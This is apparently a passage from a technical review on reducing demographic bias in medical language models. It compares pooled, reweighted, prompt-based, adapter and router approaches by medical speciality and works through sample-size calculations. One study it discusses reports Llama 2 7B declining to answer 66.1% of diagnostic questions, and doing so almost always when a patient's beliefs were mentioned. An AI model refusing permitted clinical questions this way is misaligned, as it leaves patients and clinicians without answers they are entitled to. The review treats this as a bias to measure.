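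The fourth column makes specialised training look worse than it was, because it takes the best of five other models, and one of the five is likely to do well by chance. If the speciality made no difference, the matching model would win about one time in six. Across all eight models and six fields, it won outright in 13 of 48 comparisons, compared with eight expected by chance. Llama 3.1 scored 0.3 points lower on average when trained on the same speciality than when trained on a different one. When Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 913 training questions from each field, it scored about 0.5 points higher with same-speciality training. These differences are tiny, especially since each field had only 74 to 102 test questions. The researchers shuffled the answers five times, but this added no new questions.

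They also resampled the test questions to check how robust the results were. The table for this check seems to contain a mistake, since its scores for the untrained Llama 3.1 are identical to those reported for a different model elsewhere in the paper.

### Why training in one field helped in others

Yan and colleagues think the models had already learned most of the medicine in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly shifted them from general text towards medical text. They first checked whether the specialities shared a vocabulary. On average, 63.4% of speciality-specific terms overlapped between training and test questions from the same field, compared with 32.8% between different fields. Shared terms therefore seem unlikely to explain why training on neurology questions helped as much in cardiology as training on cardiology questions did.

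They then measured the probability Llama 3.1 gave to medical terms. Training on any one speciality generally raised the probability of terms from all six, while training on social science questions lowered it. This supports their explanation, but they don't report the social science model's score on the medical exam, so practice with multiple-choice questions could still account for part of the improvement in accuracy.

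The explanation also does not fit every model. In Llama 2 7B, training on a single speciality lowered average accuracy from 37.7% to between 30.7% and 33.6%, depending on the speciality. Pooled training raised it to 39.4%.

Pooled training beat the best single-speciality training on average in seven of the eight models, but it also used far more questions, about 12,500 compared with 913 to 3,000. Llama 3.1 scored about the same after 913 cardiology questions as after 3,000, so the variety of questions may have mattered more than the number. A much larger set could still have an advantage, and training on a pooled set of 913 questions would have helped to settle this.

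Even successful pooled training did not help in every speciality. It raised Mistral-Instruct-v0.2's average accuracy from 46.9% to 49.1%, but the model's accuracy on infectious diseases fell from 48.2% to 42.7%. That drop is only about six of the 102 infectious disease questions, so it could be chance.

Yan and colleagues measured accuracy and did not vary patients' sex or ethnicity, so a model could have answered more questions correctly while treating groups less equally. Their results still weaken the assumption that a model handles each medical field separately. If training on cardiology changes a model's answers in neurology, debiasing on cardiology cases could also change them, for better or worse.

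### Teaching a model when not to answer

Other researchers have trained medical models to be fairer without dividing the training by speciality. Zahraei and Shakeri (2024), in *Detecting Bias and Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, did this with a set of 6,007 questions called BiasMD. Each question prompts the model to make an unfounded judgement about people from particular groups. An invented example is a question about which of two patients, one rich and one homeless, forgot to take a medicine. The text never gives the answer, so the correct response is always to decline to choose.

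Zahraei and Shakeri trained an adapter for ChatDoctor, an earlier medical model, on about half of these questions. ChatDoctor had answered none of the test questions correctly. The new model, EthiClinician, answered almost all of them correctly, while GPT-4 answered 90.1% correctly.

A model that refused every question would also get a perfect score on BiasMD. The researchers therefore trained and tested EthiClinician on a second dataset, DiseaseMatcher, in which refusing is wrong. Each question lists the symptoms of two patients, often with their ethnicity, beliefs or social status, and asks which of them is more likely to have a certain disease. EthiClinician chose correctly in 92.47% of cases, compared with 51.44% for ChatDoctor. Much of this improvement came from correcting ChatDoctor's tendency to nearly always pick the first patient. ChatDoctor was right 92.81% of the time when the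 first patient was the correct answer and 10.06% of the time when the second was.

The second test also showed that Llama 2 7B refused too often, giving no clear answer to 66.1% of the questions. Its accuracy was 36.5% on questions with no social details, but only 1.0% on questions that mentioned the patients' beliefs. A model that stops giving useful answers when a question mentions a patient's religion is biased, even if it never expresses a stereotype.

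EthiClinician's accuracy on DiseaseMatcher was similar whichever kind of social detail the question included, ranging from 91.0% to 94.75%. Zahraei and Shakeri do not report results by speciality, although the questions cover 700 diseases. They also assigned the social details at random, so a patient's background was never useful for diagnosis. A model trained this way might learn to ignore a patient's background even when it is relevant.

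Average results like these cannot rule out harm in one speciality. Suppose ten equally large specialities each start with a gap of five percentage points between two groups. Training reduces the gap to one point in nine of them and increases it to 12 in the tenth. The average gap falls from 5 to 2.1 points, so the training looks successful unless someone checks each speciality separately.

### Separating social details from medical facts

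*Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (2024), by Ji, Ma and colleagues, introduced EquityGuard, a method that covers both matching patients to clinical trials and answering medical questions. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the researchers had found that details such as race, income, housing and disability significantly influenced the answers of models including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on these tasks.

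EquityGuard uses contrastive learning, which generally trains a model to give similar embeddings to texts that should be treated alike and different embeddings to texts that should not. For example, a developer could take a description of a patient with diabetes, the same description with a note that the patient is homeless, and a description of a patient with asthma. Training would move the first two embeddings closer together and the third farther away. The aim is to separate social details from medical facts, so that a model matching patients to trials would treat the patient with diabetes the same with or without the note.

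Teaching a model to ignore a patient detail would work badly where that detail is medically relevant. A trial for postmenopausal women has to exclude men, so a model that had learned to ignore sex would match the wrong patients. Trial matching and question answering also span specialities, so a good average result on either task would not show that the method works in every speciality.

### Training on preferred answers

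Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used preference optimisation, as Paraschou and colleagues later did for gender questions. Poulain and colleagues created the pairs of better and worse answers automatically. A teacher model first answers a medical question that doesn't mention the patient's identity. The software then adds a random gender, race or ethnicity to the question, and the model being trained answers this version twice. The answer closer in meaning to the teacher's counts as the better one.

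The training software gives each answer a score, which is the average log-probability of its words multiplied by a constant, β. The loss is then:

loss = −ln σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer − γ)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ is the margin by which the better answer should lead. If γ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.74 when the better answer leads by 0.4 and about 0.31 when it leads by 1.5. Training therefore makes the model more likely to give answers like those it would give without information about who the patient was.

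The teacher's answer is the standard even if it is medically wrong. If both of the model's answers are biased, the training still rewards the less biased one. Poulain and colleagues also warn that someone has to check the original questions, because some differences between groups are justified.

They report that the method significantly reduced biased patterns in pain treatment, referrals and triage. They grouped the tests by task and, for pain, by whether it was acute or chronic and whether the patient had cancer. None of these categories corresponds to a speciality. Before the correction, the effect of identity varied between them, and in almost all the models it was larger for chronic pain unrelated to cancer than for the other types of pain.

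Their results from before the correction are also a reason not to rely on ordinary medical training. They tested two general models and two trained further on medical text, and the medical models showed the most bias on almost every task. Llama 3-OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending a referral or scan differed between patient groups by more than 15 percentage points in six of ten questions, and by 35 points in the worst case. The general models Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 exceeded 15 points in only two of the ten. Along with MedGemma's results in the triage audit, this suggests that broad medical training does not reliably reduce bias. The triage model may have done better because it learned one narrow decision from tens of thousands of examples.

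### What newer work adds

Researchers continue to develop general fairness training but have rarely tested it by speciality. *Enhancing Fairness in Large Language Models for Clinical Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) fine-tuned three older models on 25,020 questions with unbiased answers, which reduced stereotyped answers more than prompts did. Although the title refers to clinical applications, the test used everyday sentences adapted from StereoSet, in which the model filled a gap with a stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neutral word. A model can learn to choose the neutral word without becoming fairer in clinical decisions, such as who needs a scan.

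In Paraschou and colleagues' 2026 experiment, overall results improved, but accuracy fell on unanswerable questions about physical appearance. A medical correction could similarly improve average results while worsening them in some specialities, which would be missed without results for each speciality.

The strongest recent evidence that shared training can be enough may come from models not debiased for the test. Young and Matthews' pain audit found no significant differences using 50 expert-written cases from a collection called Q-Pain. Earlier researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same collection and found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender. Young and Matthews point out that those models came before developers began training models to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

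General training may therefore have removed a bias in pain treatment without any correction specific to that field. But the two studies used different measures, and identical answers are usually right in pain treatment. In emergency cases, by contrast, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues found that GPT-5 was no less biased than GPT-4o.

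## Ways to fit debiasing to a speciality, and how to test them

A hospital that suspects a pooled correction is failing some of its patients doesn't have to train a separate model for every department. Developers can specialise a correction a little or a lot:

| Option | What differs between specialities | What each speciality must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, with results by speciality | Only the test results | Test cases |
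| Pooled training, with specialities reweighted | How much each field counts in training | Training and test cases |
| Written instructions | The prompt | Test cases, perhaps a few worked examples |
| Separate adapters | The added weights | Training and test cases |
| A router or mixture of experts | Which added weights handle each case | Training and test cases, usually labelled by speciality |

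### Reporting pooled results by speciality

The least specialised option is to train one correction for all specialities, test it in each and turn it off where it does harm. Suppose the correction cuts the gap between men and women from 10 points to 2 in cardiology but raises it from 4 to 6 in psychiatry. A hospital could use the corrected model in cardiology and the original in psychiatry, which would leave gaps of 2 and 4 points.

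*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) describes a similar approach for patient groups. Its method trains a separate component for each group and uses these components only where no group loses accuracy.

Switching a correction off needs no extra training data, but it leaves the original bias in place. With few test cases, chance would also largely determine which corrections developers switch on or off. The BiasScore table by Benkirane and colleagues appears to be the only published comparison, by speciality, of a language model before and after debiasing, and it covers the wording of explanations, not clinical answers.

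### Changing how much each speciality counts

Developers can draw equally from each speciality so that large ones don't dominate training. But if cardiology has 1,000 cases and psychiatry has 50, the model will see each psychiatry case 20 times as often as each cardiology case. It may memorise those 50 patients and learn little that applies to others, which is called overfitting.

Another method, Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation), concentrates on whichever field is doing worst. If L₁ to Lₙ are the average losses in each field, the two aims are:

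ordinary training with equal fields: minimise (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) ÷ n

Group DRO: minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

However, a field may have a high loss because its cases are difficult or its labels are wrong, rather than because of bias. Meanwhile, a field with easy cases and a wide gap between women and men gets little attention. Developers could use each field's gap instead of its loss, but gaps measured on a few cases are noisy.

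The best medical evidence on reweighting comes from models that read images as well as text. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, trained such models on seven public datasets of X-rays, other scans and skin images, which ranged from 362 cases to about 212,000. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and the training reinforces the correct answers. Their method divides the strength of this training signal by

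√(number of cases) × average score

The method adjusts the training signal once for the dataset and once for the patient group within it, so small or poorly served groups count for more. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another and the model performs equally well on both, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from 1% to 9%.

The table shows the largest gap in F1 between patient groups defined by age and sex, averaged over four runs:

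| Training method | MedGemma-4B | QoQ-Med3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| With resampling | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| With Group DRO | 0.087 | 0.096 |
| EQPO | 0.072 | 0.053 |

Resampling and Group DRO made little difference or widened the gap slightly. EQPO reduced it modestly in one model and substantially in the other. In MedGemma, F1 improved for 25 of the 33 patient groups across the datasets. In QoQ-Med3, though, differences between groups in how often a positive diagnosis was correct grew from 16.6 to 22.7. Dai and colleagues did not train a separate correction for each dataset, so we can't tell whether that would have worked better.

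*FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write chest X-ray reports, found similar trade-offs. Reweighting and oversampling reduced some gaps but either left others fairly large or noticeably lowered report quality. Several other models had small gaps mainly because they did poorly for everyone.

### Instructions for one speciality

Giving a model written instructions requires far fewer resources than training it. A cardiology department could tell a model not to attribute chest pain to anxiety merely because the patient is a woman, and a pain clinic could tell it to ignore sex and race when choosing a painkiller. Each would need cases to test its instruction, but few or none for training. The main risk is that the model ignores the instruction or applies it so broadly that it also drops warranted differences between patient groups.

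Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested prompts within a single speciality. They took 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology*, leaving out those about diseases much more common in one sex. They wrote eight versions of each puzzle, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version three times from written descriptions of the images and three times from the images themselves.

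The researchers compared three prompts. The basic one asked for the most probable diagnosis. The "self-consistency" prompt told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and the third told it to think step by step. They then looked for significant differences in accuracy by race or sex:

| Prompt | Comparisons | Significant differences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
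| Basic | 96 | 10 | about 5 |
| Self-consistency | 96 | 4 | about 5 |
| Step by step | 96 | 0 | about 5 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts. Horiuchi and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompting may help reduce bias without making diagnoses worse.

The fall from ten to zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Across all three prompts, 14 of 288 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about 14 at the 5% level. The researchers chose not to correct for the number of tests, which they acknowledge may overstate the bias. The smallest p-value they reported was 0.02, so no difference would have survived a standard correction. The comparisons also overlap. If a model happens to do badly on the cases about Black women, that one result enters three comparisons by race and one by sex, which makes unusually high or low counts of significant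 differences more likely.

The accuracy gaps between racial groups hardly changed with the step-by-step prompt. Averaged over the three models, both kinds of input and both sexes, the published accuracies of the highest- and lowest-scoring groups differed by 1.9 percentage points with the basic prompt and 1.5 with the step-by-step prompt. When GPT-5 read the images, it was 1.5 points less accurate for Black men than for white men with the basic prompt, and this gap grew to 2.1 points with the step-by-step prompt. Neither gap was statistically significant, so a count of significant results misses the increase.

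The instruction to think step by step is also not specific to radiology. The study tested it in only one field, so the results can't show whether radiology needs a different prompt from psychiatry.

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) comes closer to a speciality-specific method. For each new intensive care patient, the software finds similar earlier patients whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly and adds their cases to the prompt. The study reports gains in both accuracy and fairness. The method needs a store of past mistakes with known outcomes, which a small department may not have, and the study applied it only to intensive care.

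A department should check what information the model receives before writing special instructions. *mFARM* (2025) found that clinical models became less fair when the prompt contained less information about the case, and that fairness dropped sharply at the lowest level of information. A speciality with brief notes could therefore appear to need its own debiasing when it really needs fuller notes.

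### One adapter per speciality

Developers could instead train a separate adapter on each speciality's cases. *FairLLaVA* suggests this can work within one field. It fine-tuned only a small share of a model's weights, with fairness as an explicit goal. This produced smaller gaps by age and gender than other fairness methods and better overall scores. The model's reports for each group also mentioned common X-ray findings about as often as they should have.

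No one appears to have published a set of debiasing adapters for several specialities, or compared such a set with one pooled adapter.

Whether separate adapters are worthwhile depends on how many cases each field has and how much the fields differ. Suppose a correction simply subtracts the gap between men and women that developers measured in the training cases. If they use *n* cases from one field, the typical error of their estimate is about √(d ÷ n), where *d* is the share of pairs in which the model gets one version right and the other wrong. If they use a large pool from every field, the error is the distance between that field's true gap and the average. Calling the typical distance *t*, a separate correction is better only if:

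n > d ÷ t²

If 10% of pairs disagree and fields' true gaps typically lie two percentage points from the average, a field needs more than 250 cases (0.10 ÷ 0.02²) for its own correction to be more accurate than the pooled one. If the gaps typically lie only one point from the average, it needs more than 1,000. In the two-point example, a separate correction for a field with 50 cases would typically miss by 4.5 points, and the pooled correction by 2.

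A weighted average of the two does slightly better than either. The best weight for the field's own estimate is n ÷ (n + d ÷ t²), or one-sixth with 50 cases, and the typical error falls to 1.8 points. Fine-tuning is more complicated than subtracting a number, but developers can apply the same principle by training a pooled correction first, then training briefly on one field's cases.

This last step may not need much data. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced bias in models that classify skin images and chest X-rays with only a few passes through a small outside dataset. Their method estimates how much each weight contributes to bias and to accuracy, then adjusts the weights accordingly. They did not test it on language models.

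Separate adapters also create problems that training scores don't measure. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so a hospital with 28 adapters would have to retrain and retest them all whenever it changed models. A patient with depression after a heart attack might get different advice depending on whether a cardiologist or a psychiatrist opened the record. A patient who arrives with unexplained weight loss doesn't yet belong to any speciality, so no adapter clearly applies.

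### Routers and mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts can handle patients who belong to several fields. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) gives the general formula:

output = α₁(x) × f₁(x) + α₂(x) × f₂(x) + … + α_K(x) × f_K(x)

Here *x* is the case, each *f* is an expert, and each α is a weight between 0 and 1 that another network, the gate, calculates from the case. For the patient with depression after a heart attack, the gate might give the cardiology expert a weight of 0.6 and the psychiatry expert 0.4. A router is a gate that uses only one or a few of the experts for each case.

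Benkirane and colleagues suggested this design for future work. The closest recent test of it measured accuracy, not bias. In *Conditional Rank Allocation for Taxonomy-Aware Medical Language Model Adaptation*, Dong, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a 16-component adapter for Qwen3-8B. For each exam question, a router picks four components based on the question's text, speciality and task type, such as diagnosis or treatment. *Clinically Structured Rank-Gated LoRA for Cross-Benchmark Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar router.

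Dong and colleagues used 4,200 training questions each time but varied how many specialities the questions came from. With one speciality, their router was only 0.08 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary shared adapter. With seven, it was 1.94 points more accurate, averaged over five training runs. This is reasonable evidence that adapting to the type of question becomes more useful as the training set becomes more varied. But they did not repeat the test with different combinations of specialities, and their seven categories include pharmacy, nursing and public health, which are broader than cardiology or psychiatry.

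In the main test, replacing the speciality and task labels with random ones reduced accuracy from 69.69% to 68.72%, close to the shared adapter's 68.43%. The router's accuracy dropped only slightly, to 69.31%, when 30% of the labels were wrong at test time. It was also nearly as fast as the shared adapter, taking 431 milliseconds per question compared with 418. Three systems that combine ready-made adapters scored between 67.5% and 68.0%, slightly below the shared adapter, but their adapters were trained differently, so the comparison isn't fair.

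A router could reduce bias in the same way, but it could also introduce bias. If it reads the patient's sex along with the symptoms, it might send women with chest pain to the psychiatry expert more often than men. Developers would need to test the router itself with counterfactual pairs.

In medicine, researchers have used mixtures of experts for fairness, but divided the experts by patient group instead of by speciality. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) did this for skin disease diagnosis in *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*. Accuracy rose substantially, but fairness was only comparable to that of earlier methods. No published study appears to have tested whether dividing experts by speciality reduces bias.

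### When a fair model moves to a new setting

A correction that works in one place may fail in another. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested a change of clinical field inside one Boston hospital. Their model was a neural network, not a language model, and it predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. They developed it on patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units and then tested it on patients from two cardiac units. They also adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. These were the largest gaps in accuracy between age groups, in percentage points:

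| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | about 7 | about 7 |
| After the correction | 0.8 | 11.4 |

The correction nearly eliminated the gap in the general units, where the researchers had fitted it, but widened the gap in cardiac care. The two gaps were about equal before the correction but followed different patterns. Patients aged 45 to 64 got relatively poor predictions in the general units and relatively good ones in the cardiac units, so a correction that helped them in the general units could easily overcorrect in the cardiac units. The cardiac patients were also older and more often male (65% compared with 50%), and they received different treatments.

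This is the clearest evidence from medicine that correcting bias in one field can increase it in another. It doesn't show that pooled debiasing would do the same, because the correction used no cardiac patients. Schrouff and colleagues point out that methods that adapt to each setting produce one model per setting, which won't suit every hospital.

Moving a model to another hospital can cause similar problems within one speciality. In the same study, a model that diagnosed skin conditions from photographs had a largest gap between age groups of 1.05 points on American patients and 12.86 on Colombian ones. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and several fairness methods, and tested them on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States.

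The fairness methods worked well in Boston. Ordinary models missed enlarged hearts about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another, and some corrected models closed this gap with similar overall accuracy. Accuracy carried over reliably to the other hospitals, but fairness did not. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic studied, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

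Models stayed fairest outside Boston when their internal representations contained the least information about the patient's age, sex or race. Choosing a model this way worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. But this method is risky where these characteristics are medically relevant, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues accept that a model should use sex when sex directly affects the disease.

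Newer results are mixed. Yan, Chen and colleagues report that SWiFT outperformed other methods on several outside datasets. *FoMoH* (2025) found that a health-record model pre-trained at Stanford consistently made worse predictions at Columbia University's medical centre than one pre-trained there. Columbia's records contained about 118 distinct events per patient per year, compared with 29 at Stanford, so a model could perform worse at Columbia even if the patients were similar. A hospital that uses another hospital's cardiology adapter should therefore test it again on its own patients.

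### How many cases a speciality needs

Researchers can test for an accuracy gap between men and women with counterfactual pairs. Pairs in which both answers are right, or both wrong, don't reveal which sex does better, so the calculation depends on the share that disagree. The required number of original cases is:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

Here *d* is again that share, and *g* is the gap in accuracy. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. With 10% of pairs disagreeing and a gap of three points:

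n = [1.96 × 0.316 + 0.84 × 0.315]² ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 870

In a typical sample of this size, the model would get only the man's version right in about 57 pairs and only the woman's in about 30, or the reverse.

Testing seven specialities creates a further problem. Even if none has a gap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by seven, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.69:

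| Gap in accuracy | Pairs that disagree | Cases to test one field | Cases per field to test seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 310 | 500 |
| 3 points | 10% | 870 | 1,380 |
| 3 points | 20% | 1,740 | 2,770 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1,960 | 3,120 |

Testing seven fields for a three-point gap takes about 9,700 cases in total. Even with that many, if all seven had such a gap, the chance of detecting every one would be only about 21% (0.8⁷, treating the fields as independent). Showing that the gap is three points larger in one field than in another takes about twice as many cases in each field, because both estimates are uncertain.

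By this standard, the radiology study had enough cases to detect gaps of about five points but not two. Benkirane and colleagues' small test set would probably contain only one or two disagreements per field, but significance at the 5% level requires at least six, all in the same direction.

There are too few journal puzzles to reach these numbers, as Benkirane and colleagues found only 1,734 across all specialities. Hospital records are more promising. Young and Matthews used records from one emergency department to build nearly 1,200 pairs for each type of complaint.

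### The missing experiment

No one appears to have compared pooled, speciality-specific and mixed debiasing of a medical language model on the same data. A fair test could use seven specialities with 700 training cases each and start every version from the same model:

| Version | Training cases | Models per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, without balanced groups | 4,900 from all fields | 1 |
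| Pooled debiasing | 4,900 from all fields | 1 |
| Small pooled debiasing | 100 from each field | 1 |
| Speciality-specific debiasing | 700 from one field | 7 |
| Mixed debiasing | All 4,900, then 700 from one field again | 7 |

The experiment includes two pooled versions because "the same data budget" can mean the same total number of cases or the same number per model. A hospital with 4,900 cases could train one model on all of them or seven models on 700 each. That comparison favours pooling, since the pooled model gets seven times as many examples. The small pooled version gets as many examples as each specialist model, so comparing those two would show whether relevant cases help more than varied ones. Both should also be trained for the same number of steps.

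Researchers would repeat each version about five times with different random settings and test every model in all seven fields, using patients who appear in none of the training sets. Testing the cardiology model on psychiatric cases would measure spillover directly and show what happens when a router sends a patient to the wrong expert. They would record accuracy for each group as well as the gap between groups. They would also need to choose the main comparison in advance, so that they couldn't later pick whichever field happened to favour their theory.

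With 9,700 test cases in two versions each, the 85 trained models and the original model would produce about 1.7 million answers. That is feasible, since Omar and colleagues collected a similar number of recommendations in their emergency department audit. Preparing the cases would be harder, because clinicians would have to check nearly 15,000 of them to decide whether the male and female versions should have the same answer. At five minutes per case, this would take about 1,200 hours.

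A smaller trial could start with two specialities in which a model is biased in opposite directions, because separate corrections have the best chance of beating a pooled one there. It would need about 1,050 test cases in each field to detect a three-point gap. If the separate corrections did no better even in these two specialities, a hospital would have little reason to pay for 28 of them.
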